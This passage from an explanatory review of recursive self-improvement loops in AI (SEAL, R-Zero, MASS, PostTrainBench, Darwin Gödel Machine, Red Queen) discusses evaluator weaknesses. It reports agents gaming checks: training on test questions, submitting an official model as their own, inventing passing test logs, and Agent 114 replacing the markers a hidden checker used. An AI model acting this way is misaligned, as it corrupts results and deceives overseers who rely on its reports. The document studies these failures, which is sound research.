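where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training adjusts only B and A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of width 32, the width used in SIA, has about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Adding BA to W gives an ordinary model with changed weights.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning. The main experiment tested whether a model could absorb the facts in a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later, without seeing the passage. Each round has four steps:

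1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate "self-edits", such as lists of statements that follow from the passage.
2. For each self-edit, a training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that produced the best copies, so that it learns to write more useful ones.

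SEAL uses the temporary copies only to score the self-edits. The lasting change affects how well the model writes training data, and the retrained model writes the next round of self-edits, so SEAL is a fairly direct attempt to train the improver. However, its self-edits can supply only training data and settings, which a human-written procedure turns into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

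The model in the passage experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights:

| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% |
| The passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and self-edits after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% |

After two rounds, the small model wrote training data for itself that was about as useful as data from a much stronger model. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to prepare examples and which training settings to use for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent, but the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with a good choice of settings.

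The researchers then applied self-edits for one passage after another to a single model. As the edits accumulated, performance on the earlier passages gradually declined, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each new edit changes weights that also store older knowledge, and SEAL's reward includes no penalty for forgetting. The researchers had not tried to prevent this and present the result as a baseline.

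Any loop that retrains a model's weights can make the model forget earlier skills. The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists retained abilities as a criterion separate from gains on the task. If a model gains ten points on each new skill it learns but loses two on every earlier one, the first skill will have lost all ten of its points by the time the model has learned six. A test of only the newest skill would still show a ten-point gain each time.

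SEAL is also slow, because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it. The loop therefore takes much more compute than most reinforcement learning with language models.

### Models that invent their own problems

SEAL depends on passages and questions from outside the model. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues described in May 2025, a single model invents programming puzzles and solves them. In some puzzles, the model gets a short Python program and an input and has to work out the output. In others, it has to find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checks each answer by running the code.

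The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for writing useful ones. If it solves a puzzle in a share p of its attempts, the reward for having written it is

r = 1 − p if p > 0, and r = 0 if p = 0.

The model earns no reward for writing a puzzle that it always solves, because it would learn nothing from it, or one that it never solves, since that puzzle may be impossible. It earns 0.75 for writing a puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts. The rewards for writing and solving puzzles train the same weights, so the puzzles become harder as the model gets better at solving them.

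Without any human-written problems, this training raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight coding model on mathematics and programming benchmarks by 10.2 points. A 3-billion-weight version gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-weight version gained 13.2. The smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones were still improving at that stage.

R-Zero, published by Huang and colleagues three months later, applies the idea to mathematics questions whose answers no program checks. It starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each of them several times. If a share p of the Solver's attempts agree on the most common answer, the Challenger's main reward is

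r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|.

The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree and falls to zero when all of them do. The Solver then trains on these questions, treating its own most common answer as correct. Both copies keep their new weights for the next round.

With Qwen3-4B, the Solver's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 and 49.1 in the next two. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers in the Solver's training data fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. As the Challenger's questions became harder, the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often, and the loop had no way to detect these errors. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by running code to check answers, but it can only use tasks whose answers can be checked this way.

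Gains do not always shrink from the beginning. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on its own attempts at reasoning problems and tested it on four sets of mathematics competition questions:

| Training step | Average accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 7,463 |
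| 30 | 66.4% | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 20,050 |

Accuracy rose by 4.5, 16.7 and 23.8 points over the first three intervals, then stopped rising while the answers kept getting longer. Three growing gains in a row are therefore weak evidence that a fourth will follow. The tests used the model with its reasoning mode switched off, so training may have partly taught it to reason at length without that mode. If so, the larger gains came from drawing out an ability the model already had, and they ended once the model was using that ability fully.

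### Collapse

Repeated training on model output can also destroy information. If a model uses a rare phrase in 1 percent of its sentences, and its successor learns only from 100 of that model's sentences, the chance that none contains the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. In that case, the successor never learns the phrase and can't pass it on. Over many generations, common material replaces rare material.

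Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation on text from the one before, and its predictions of real text got worse. The damage was much smaller when every generation also trained on a tenth of the original human-written text.

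Most of the loops described here select their training data for quality, which Shumailov and colleagues did not do. Selection keeps out many errors but doesn't bring back lost variety. If a model has two correct ways to solve a problem and uses one nine times as often, most of its correct examples will show that one. Training on these correct examples may make the other method even rarer.

### SIA, where one model trains another

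SIA has three parts. A "meta-agent" writes the first scaffold from a description of the task. The task agent, gpt-oss-120b running in its scaffold, attempts the task. A "feedback agent" reads the full record of the attempt, including every prompt, answer, tool result and score, and decides what to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is used for both the meta-agent and the feedback agent.

The feedback agent can either rewrite the scaffold or choose a training method and use it to update gpt-oss-120b's weights. It can switch back and forth, but in all three reported tasks it edited the scaffold until progress stalled and then started training the weights.

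Hebbar and colleagues compared the best result from scaffold edits alone with the best result after weight training:

| Task | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching legal cases to charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Running time of a GPU program, in microseconds | about 14,260 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Cleaning up genetic data, score up to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

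For the second task, the agent had to write a fast program for one of the main calculations in AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scaffold edits made the program only 1.14 times as fast as at the start, while weight training brought that to about 14 times. Most of the programs the model wrote either failed to compile or ran slowly, so the feedback agent chose a training method that concentrates on rare successes. An attempt with reward r gets a weight proportional to

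e^(r/β),

where a smaller β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. With β = 0.3, an attempt with a reward of 1.3 gets about 95 percent of the total weight when the other three attempts in the group each have a reward of 0.1.

In the third task, the agent worked on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, which often miss genes that are active. Scaffold edits tuned the settings of an existing method until its score stopped rising. After the first weight update, the model added two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative values. Both changes make sense because the data are counts, but the scaffold-only loop had never tried them.

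Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight training provides knowledge of a subject that no scaffold edit can supply. Their results support a weaker claim, that training found solutions the scaffold edits had missed. Claude could have added the two rounding lines to the scaffold, for example. Training also generates and scores many more attempts, which helps in a search for one fast program even if the model never improves. Giving the frozen model the same number of attempts would help separate the effect of updated weights from that of extra attempts. The legal result also relied on the test cases for its training rewards.

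The feedback agent's weights never change. Training makes gpt-oss-120b better at the task, and the feedback agent sees the new results, but it still uses the same Claude model to choose its next action. Hebbar and colleagues say the choice between scaffold and weights depends on a frozen model's judgment. As future work, they propose training that judgment across many tasks, which they think would make the structure "genuinely recursive".

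### MASS, where the same model does every job

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), a method from Lee, Xu and colleagues, comes closer to the recursive idea because one set of weights acts as the worker, the evaluator and the designer of the team. The surrounding coding agent, qwen-code, stays the same.

The first half of a cycle changes only text. The model writes a plan for a team of sub-agents. The plan gives each sub-agent a role, instructions and a list of what it must report back, and sets the order in which the orchestrator calls them. The model carries out a task under the plan and compares the result with the best one so far. If it judges the new result better, it keeps the new plan. It then writes another plan, using its comments on the earlier ones.

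The second half changes the weights:

1. The model carries out each training task 18 times under the best plan it found.
2. It compares the results in pairs. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a ranking.
3. The transcripts of the top 15 runs become training examples, and the 16th is set aside to monitor the training.
4. The researchers' program removes the plan from the orchestrator's prompt in these transcripts.
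5. The model trains to reproduce what the orchestrator and sub-agents wrote.

Because of the fourth step, the model is trained on examples in which well-organized teamwork follows the task, with no plan calling for it. It learned to work this way without a plan. The original model delegated work successfully in 1 of 110 such runs, compared with 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. The number of runs in which one sub-agent picked up code that another had finished rose from 1 to 42 and then 83.

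The training tasks were long research assignments in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy and writing a report on it. GPT-5.5 generated twelve of these. Three were kept out of the training, and the model found no better plan for one of the others, which left eight to train on. The first cycle yielded 119 transcripts, and fine-tuning on them took about 19 hours on six high-end GPUs, not counting the time spent searching for plans or producing the transcripts.

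| | Original | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the original on three new tasks | – | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 29% | 30% | 32% |
| DSBench | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Agreement with outside judges | 73% | 91% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the loop, judged the outputs to determine the win rates. ScienceAgentBench and DSBench test scientific programming and data analysis, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

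The gain of 1.2 to 1.6 times in performance per output token can come from higher scores or shorter output. On MLR-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the score rose by about half, from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench it rose by only 2 percent, well within the variation between runs, so almost all the improvement must come from shorter output. On Terminal-Bench the model declined slightly, which may be noise.

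The retrained model also became a better improver. The researchers had the original model carry out its own plans and plans written by the model after one cycle. The outside judges preferred the results of the newer plans in 64 percent of comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference came from the planning. This resembles a swap test in which the improver's weights change, which the scaffold experiments could not do. However, the retrained model had trained on eight of the twelve tasks, so this is only partly a test on new problems.

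In direct comparison, the second version beat the first in 60.8 percent of judgments, while the first beat the original in 53.9 percent. The researchers suggest that better planning and judging may partly explain the larger second gain, but the difference could easily be chance because there were only three test tasks and two cycles. They leave faster gains per cycle to future work.

In this experiment, self-evaluation was less of a problem than poor planning, even though a model that judges its own work has the same blind spots in both roles. Using GPT-5.5 only as the evaluator helped less than using it as both evaluator and planner. Qwen found plans that all the outside judgments favored on 11 of the 12 tasks, but it took longer. Its progress was also erratic, and it sometimes followed a very good plan with a much worse one.

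Lee, Xu and colleagues also tested whether transcripts of teams make better training data than transcripts of single agents. A model trained on team transcripts won 68.3 percent of comparisons with the original model, while one trained on single-agent transcripts won 64.0 percent, despite processing about 1.4 times as much training text. The teams' work was better to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

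### Agents that fine-tune small models

People designed the training procedure in MASS, whereas *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can devise one itself. Agents received a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. A base model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions. The agent must find or create training data, write the training code and produce a better model. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or substitute a different model.

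In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but the job hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38 percent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run and fixed a loading error caused by a missing file. The model, which had solved none of the test problems at the start, then solved 28.7 percent. A last run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 percent. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude.

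The full benchmark combines four small models with seven tests. The average gives more weight to tests on which companies' own training brought smaller gains, so a point on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, counts about three times as much as one on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. In March 2026 the results were:

| Model | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
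| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| The companies' official trained versions | 51.1% |

Putting worked examples in the prompt produces much of the agents' gain without changing any weights. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a little fine-tuning fixes that. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily this way, but thought matching the official models would need more advanced methods.

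Agents beat the official versions on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on BFCL, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. But Google had trained its model for a wide range of uses, while the agent could use all ten hours to train for one test.

Newer agents have come much closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports results for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B. The three best general-purpose agents in its comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3:

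| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 | 49.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
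| Python functions (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 44.8 |

The untrained Qwen model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed nearly four-fifths of the gap to the official version. In March, the best agent had closed a little over a third of the gap averaged over four models. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-4B may be easier to train than the others. The official version also has to do all seven tasks with one set of weights, while the agents could train a separate model for each.

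### How the agents cheated

Some of the agents broke the rules of PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues used a language model as a judge to inspect each run's code and data, and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. In the benchmark's later round of tests, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had none.

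Some methods were subtler than others. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times, and its code included a comment about overfitting to the test. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data that was supposed to be original, in one case changing only the function names by adding a suffix. In other runs, it looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at them. After several training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

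Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling dataset labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without noticing. The same agent beat Google on this test, although a flagged run would have received the base model's score. In another run, the agent wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway, by which time the rule had probably dropped out of its context.

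Test contamination would do more harm in a loop than on a leaderboard, where it produces a wrong entry. If an agent trains its successor on the test, the successor gets a high score without a comparable gain in ability. If the loop keeps successors according to that score, it will build on a model whose score overstates its ability.

### Closing the loop

In PostTrainBench, the agent's own weights stay fixed, and the model it trains is far too weak to take over the agent's job. Most efforts to raise the scores have changed the agent's scaffold. For example, DataMaster uses a tree to organize attempts at preparing data, and AutoTrainess breaks the job into explicit stages.

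*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead trains the model that does the training. It generates many practice tasks in which an agent must fine-tune a model, then uses records of agents doing this work to train a model that can do it better. To close the loop, that model would have to train a successor that is even better at training models. Companies already use AI at many stages of training commercial frontier models, but on a much larger scale and with people in charge.

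Each arrow in the table points from the model that directs or supplies the training to the model being trained. Training in Absolute Zero and the distillation experiment is continuous, so it has steps instead of distinct rounds.

| System | Who trains whom | Trained model improves the next round? | Rounds | Gain | Plateau or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Qwen2.5-7B → itself | Yes | 2 | 39.7% to 47.0% on questions about passages | Forgets earlier passages as edits accumulate |
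| Absolute Zero | 7B coding model → itself | Yes | Continuous | 10.2 points | 3B version levels off after about 200 steps |
| R-Zero | Two copies of Qwen3-4B → each other | Yes | 3 | 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics | Most of the gain comes in round 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Qwen3-14B → itself | Yes | 50 steps | 21.4% to 65.2% in mathematics | No gain after step 30 |
| SIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 → gpt-oss-120b | No, it only does the task | One switch to weight training per task | 50.0% to 70.1% on legal cases | Scaffold edits stall first |
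| MASS | Qwen3.6-27B → itself | Yes | 2 | 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per output token | No gain on Terminal-Bench |
| PostTrainBench | GPT-5.6 Sol → Qwen3-4B | No | 1 | 4.5 to 36.5 | Opus 4.5 levels off after about 5 of 10 hours |

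## How evaluators limit and mislead the loop

Every loop described so far keeps the changes that its evaluator scores well. If the evaluator can't detect an improvement, the loop keeps it only by luck, and if the evaluator rewards worthless changes, the loop accumulates them. A coding agent scored only by unit tests, for example, gets no credit for code that is easier to maintain. The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, describes every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment.

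Even widely used tests are flawed. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect the tasks in 168 benchmarks. The agent found critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong answers, in more than a quarter of them. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent. A loop that uses such tasks to select changes will sometimes discard a good change because the test was wrong.

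### From proof checkers to self-judgment

The survey ranks the signals a loop can use by how far one can trust them:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Covers only what someone has stated formally |
| Execution feedback | Running tests or a benchmark | Wrong code can pass, and loops eventually game a fixed benchmark |
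| Learned judge | A language model that grades essays | Limited by the judge's own competence |
| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence in its answer | The easiest to game |

Demonstrated gains tend to follow this order. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which discover algorithms by writing programs and scoring them, use signals from the top two levels. Models that try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail and sometimes make their answers worse. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Strong signals are also most common in mathematics and programming, where gains are easier to measure, so the kind of task may explain part of the pattern.

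The Mirror Loop study, which the survey covers, tested the bottom level directly. Models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. It rose again after a single verification step in the third round. New information doesn't necessarily make a revision better, but a model that mostly rephrases itself is unlikely to be improving.

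A judge may also perform worse than its place in the ranking suggests. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) examines a platform that fine-tunes models on records of agents' work. Before training, a language model judge scored the diversity of the data, and the platform rejected data that scored too low. The judge was told to reward a wide range of source tasks and to penalize data dominated by a few of them. The developers had assumed that it worked because it always returned a score, but when they tested it in 172 settings, it followed only half of its instructions.

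### The faked test logs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained 30 points on SWE-bench in its main run, provides a well-documented case of reward hacking. An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes how the problem began. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context became very long, it sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call as text instead of making a real one. In one case it wrote a command to run six tests but never ran them, then made up output in which they all passed and explained what each had verified.

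These false logs then became part of the agent's context. Sakana AI reported that, as a result, the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests. The false logs didn't directly raise the agent's benchmark score, which came from hidden tests that the researchers ran separately.

The researchers then ran a side experiment that tasked the system with correcting this habit. They tested each agent on three tasks and gave it up to two points per task, one for a log without imaginary tool calls and one for using real tools throughout. To catch imaginary calls, the scaffold added special markers to the record of each real one. If the model imitated that record, the markers would appear in its own text, where the checking program looked for them.

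In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points honestly, building on better logging and on edits that removed invented tool output from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still made imaginary tool calls. It had replaced the markers that the checking program looked for with a different record format, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the program could not detect those calls.

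The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they saw more hacking when they left it visible. They caught agent 114 because the system keeps a record of every edit. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, which could look like routine cleanup. But the system selects agents by score, whatever the model's reason for an edit, and here it favored the agent that disabled the check over the one that partly solved the problem.

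The check was vulnerable because it relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. Other agents have exploited different weaknesses. In PostTrainBench, some trained on test questions. According to the essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent in another benchmark, the Meta-Agent Challenge, wrote a program that failed on purpose so that the error messages would reveal the answers.

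### When a test runs out of room

A fixed test can stop being useful even if no agent cheats. In a control experiment for *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned to write scientific papers that an unchanging AI reviewer would accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. The loop could then no longer identify a better writer, because no writer could score higher. The papers may still have been poor, since the reviewer matched human decisions on other papers only 78 percent of the time.

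Tests lose their usefulness well before the score reaches 100 percent. Suppose a change halves an agent's failures on a benchmark of 100 tasks. If the agent solved 50 percent before, the change adds 25 points, five times the typical variation from luck. If it solved 98 percent, the change adds one point, less than the typical variation of 1.4 points, so the loop would often miss the improvement.

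Learned judges have a similar limit. *VeriFine* (2026), a paper on AI for robots, notes that self-improvement runs into bottlenecks when the judge nears the limit of its ability, and that a small amount of human guidance may then be needed to recalibrate the judge.

### A model that rewards its own mistakes

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same wrong answer seven times. If the loop treats the most common answer as correct, training will reward the seven wrong answers, and the model may then give that answer nine times out of ten, making it more consistent but less accurate. The survey calls this a self-confirming loop. In one study the survey covers, rewards based on a model's confidence were too high for its most confident mistakes.

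R-Zero's training data became less accurate as its questions got harder, which shows how such errors can build up. Chen and colleagues cite another self-play study, in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same.

Agents that write their own tests face the same problem. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares scores from such tests with scores from an evaluation that the agent never sees. Writing easier tests can raise the first score but not the second.

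New questions alone do not reveal these errors if the same judge grades the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore require a final test to use tasks that the loop did not use to select changes, and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the loop. A different model from the same family may still share those errors. MASS used models from other companies to judge its final results.

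### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Even an unbiased evaluator produces misleading scores when a loop picks the highest of many. The first section's example had twenty equally good prompts, so the winner's apparent gain was all luck. In most loops some changes really are better than others, and the winner's score reflects both quality and luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give formulas for separating the two. In simplified form, the change with the highest score has on average

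measured gain = m + κ √(s² + e²),

real gain = m + κ s² / √(s² + e²).

Here m is the average real effect of the proposed changes, s is how much those effects vary, and e is the typical error from testing on a limited number of tasks. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.03 for the best of four to about 1.77 for the best of 16.

Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and tries 16 changes. On average they neither help nor harm, so m is 0, and their real effects typically vary by 3 points. Testing each change on 156 tasks gives an error of about 4 points. The square root is then 5, so the winner appears to gain about 8.8 points but really gains 3.2. With other test sizes, the results would be:

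| Tasks in the test | Typical error | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 8 points | 15.1 | 1.9 |
| 156 | 4 points | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 624 | 2 points | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The smallest test produces the largest reported gain but the smallest real one. If the average change lowers performance by 3 points, the reported and real gains in the middle row both fall by 3, to 5.8 and 0.2 points.

Harmful changes are common. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites did.

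The researchers also tested the results on 600 held-out questions that the loop had not used for selection. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out score. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The problem was worst when there was little left to improve. In four runs with a newer Qwen model that started from a good instruction, selection on 16 questions produced an apparent gain of 12.5 points in question classification, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points. With the banking requests, the apparent gain was 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy did not change.

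Held-out tests correct for this because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 held-out questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and took a tenth of the compute needed to run the loop with 16 questions. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred questions. Repeatedly using the held-out questions to choose between versions inflates those scores too.

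A held-out test can show that a loop has made no progress, but it doesn't improve how the loop selects changes. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, and none reliably improved the final result. Using more questions to select changes helped with question classification but not with mathematics.

Many studies skip these checks. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that Chen and colleagues examined, 60 percent tested on tasks that were not used for selection. Just 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results, which is the only way to tell whether a gain came from one lucky run.

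### The Red Queen method

If a fixed evaluator stops being useful, one solution is to improve it along with the agent. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA, the startup Flower Labs and other institutions built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to do this. The University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, presented the system as a way past the "evaluation ceiling".

Changing the evaluator carelessly would make scores meaningless, since an agent could appear to improve only because its judge had become more lenient. *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), a blog post by Iacob and colleagues, explains how the system tries to prevent this:

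1. Each version of the program contains agents that do the work, such as a paper writer, and evaluators, such as a reviewer. It also contains a meta-agent that can edit all of them.
2. The search uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of judging agents by their descendants. The evaluator in use stays fixed for a whole phase.
3. At the end of the phase, the current evaluator and its challengers judge examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The researchers call this set the anchor.
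4. A challenger takes over only if it does better on the anchor, after an allowance for luck. The system then deletes every score that the old evaluator gave, and the next phase begins.

The allowance for luck favors evaluators with longer records. If a challenger gets 9 of 10 examples right, the system counts its accuracy as only about 64 percent because the sample is so small. An incumbent with 80 of 100 right counts as about 73 percent, so it keeps its place. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, which keeps total re-scoring below twice the number of evaluations in the run.

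The researchers compared the method with a similar search that used fixed evaluators:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing papers | Share accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Writing olympiad proofs | Average from three AI graders, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | Share of 28 tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Share of 166 tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |

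The programming results differ by only two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, so luck could explain both. On proofs, the method at first only matched the fixed search, and reaching the higher score took about four times as many tokens. One of the three graders came from the Red Queen search itself. Without that grader, the average falls to 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a system built by human experts.

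The gain in paper writing is much larger, and it remains without the reviewer that came from the Red Queen search, with acceptance rates of 42 percent against 26. But the other three reviewers had very different standards, accepting 2, 43 and 81 percent of the same writer's papers. No human expert judged the papers or the proofs.

It is also unclear how much the improving reviewer contributed on DeepSWE. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 percent of the patches that failed the tests. The winning coder appeared after the third replacement, so the reviewer's verdicts could hardly have guided the search to it, though later reviewers may have helped identify it as the best. The last reviewer accepted only 21 percent of failing patches, but also only 35 percent of correct ones.

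Scoring the candidates used about two-thirds of the tokens in the paper, proof and Polyglot runs. Finding the best DeepSWE coder took 587 million tokens, compared with 429 million for the fixed search. On Polyglot, however, the method reached a higher score than the best earlier method with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. In another experiment, the researchers used GPT-5.5 only to propose edits and a cheaper model to review papers, which cut the search cost to about a thirteenth with similar accuracy. Nicholas Lane, who led the work, called it "a narrow result".

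### Whether the limit is gone

The Red Queen method lets the evaluator improve, but the anchor limits how far. Iacob and colleagues proved that if every comparison covers a whole anchor of N equally weighted examples, the system can replace its evaluator at most N times. Each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the last. Once an evaluator gets all of them right, the system can't use the anchor to identify a better one. If the human decisions in the anchor are wrong or biased, the search will favor evaluators that reproduce those errors.

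The limit has therefore moved from a fixed judge to a set of human decisions. This is still useful, because people can label a few hundred examples once and the search can turn them into a judge that scores thousands of new papers. Other systems depend on similar labels. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also improves the evaluation measure along with the agent, and keeps the measure tied to a small reference set. *Veritas* (2026) improves a system that writes checks for agents' work, and keeps an edit only if the checks then agree better with official labels on separate validation tasks. Only 4 of 32 rounds produced such an edit.

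Iacob and colleagues hope to overcome the anchor's limits by adding other goals. Their first attempt addressed a bias in AI reviewers, which accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Whenever the system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but its accuracy on human papers was 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the reviewer from the fixed search. The anchor contained no AI-written papers, so it could not have corrected this bias. But people chose the new goal, and it rewards rejecting every AI-written paper in the collection, including any that deserved acceptance.

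A loop can reach its evaluator's limit more efficiently without raising that limit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* shows this with an agent that repairs small logic programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, showing the agent examples of its errors reduced the number of checks it needed but did not let it solve any new kind of task. It could do so only after a change in the permissions that determined which programs the checker could accept.

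A better evaluator also can't show whether a loop is working on the right problem. The July survey uses the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that has an honest, reliable evaluator but keeps improving at something no longer worth doing. The survey's ranking of signals assumes that someone has already chosen what to measure. In AI research that choice is a large part of the work, and agents' research judgment is still weak.

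## Agents that run machine-learning experiments

A better scaffold gets more out of an existing model, while a better training method can improve every model later trained with it, including those that run the next generation of agents. AI agents can now write training code, run hundreds of experiments on it and keep the changes that raise a score, but they do much worse on research questions that have no score.

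### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by repeatedly generating variants and scoring them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic evaluator, and AlphaEvolve stores the best correct variants in a database. The database works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, except that it holds solutions to an outside problem rather than versions of the agent.

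One such problem came from the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one kind of calculation on the chips, in this case multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to divide the matrices into blocks. Google DeepMind reported that the kernel became 23 percent faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

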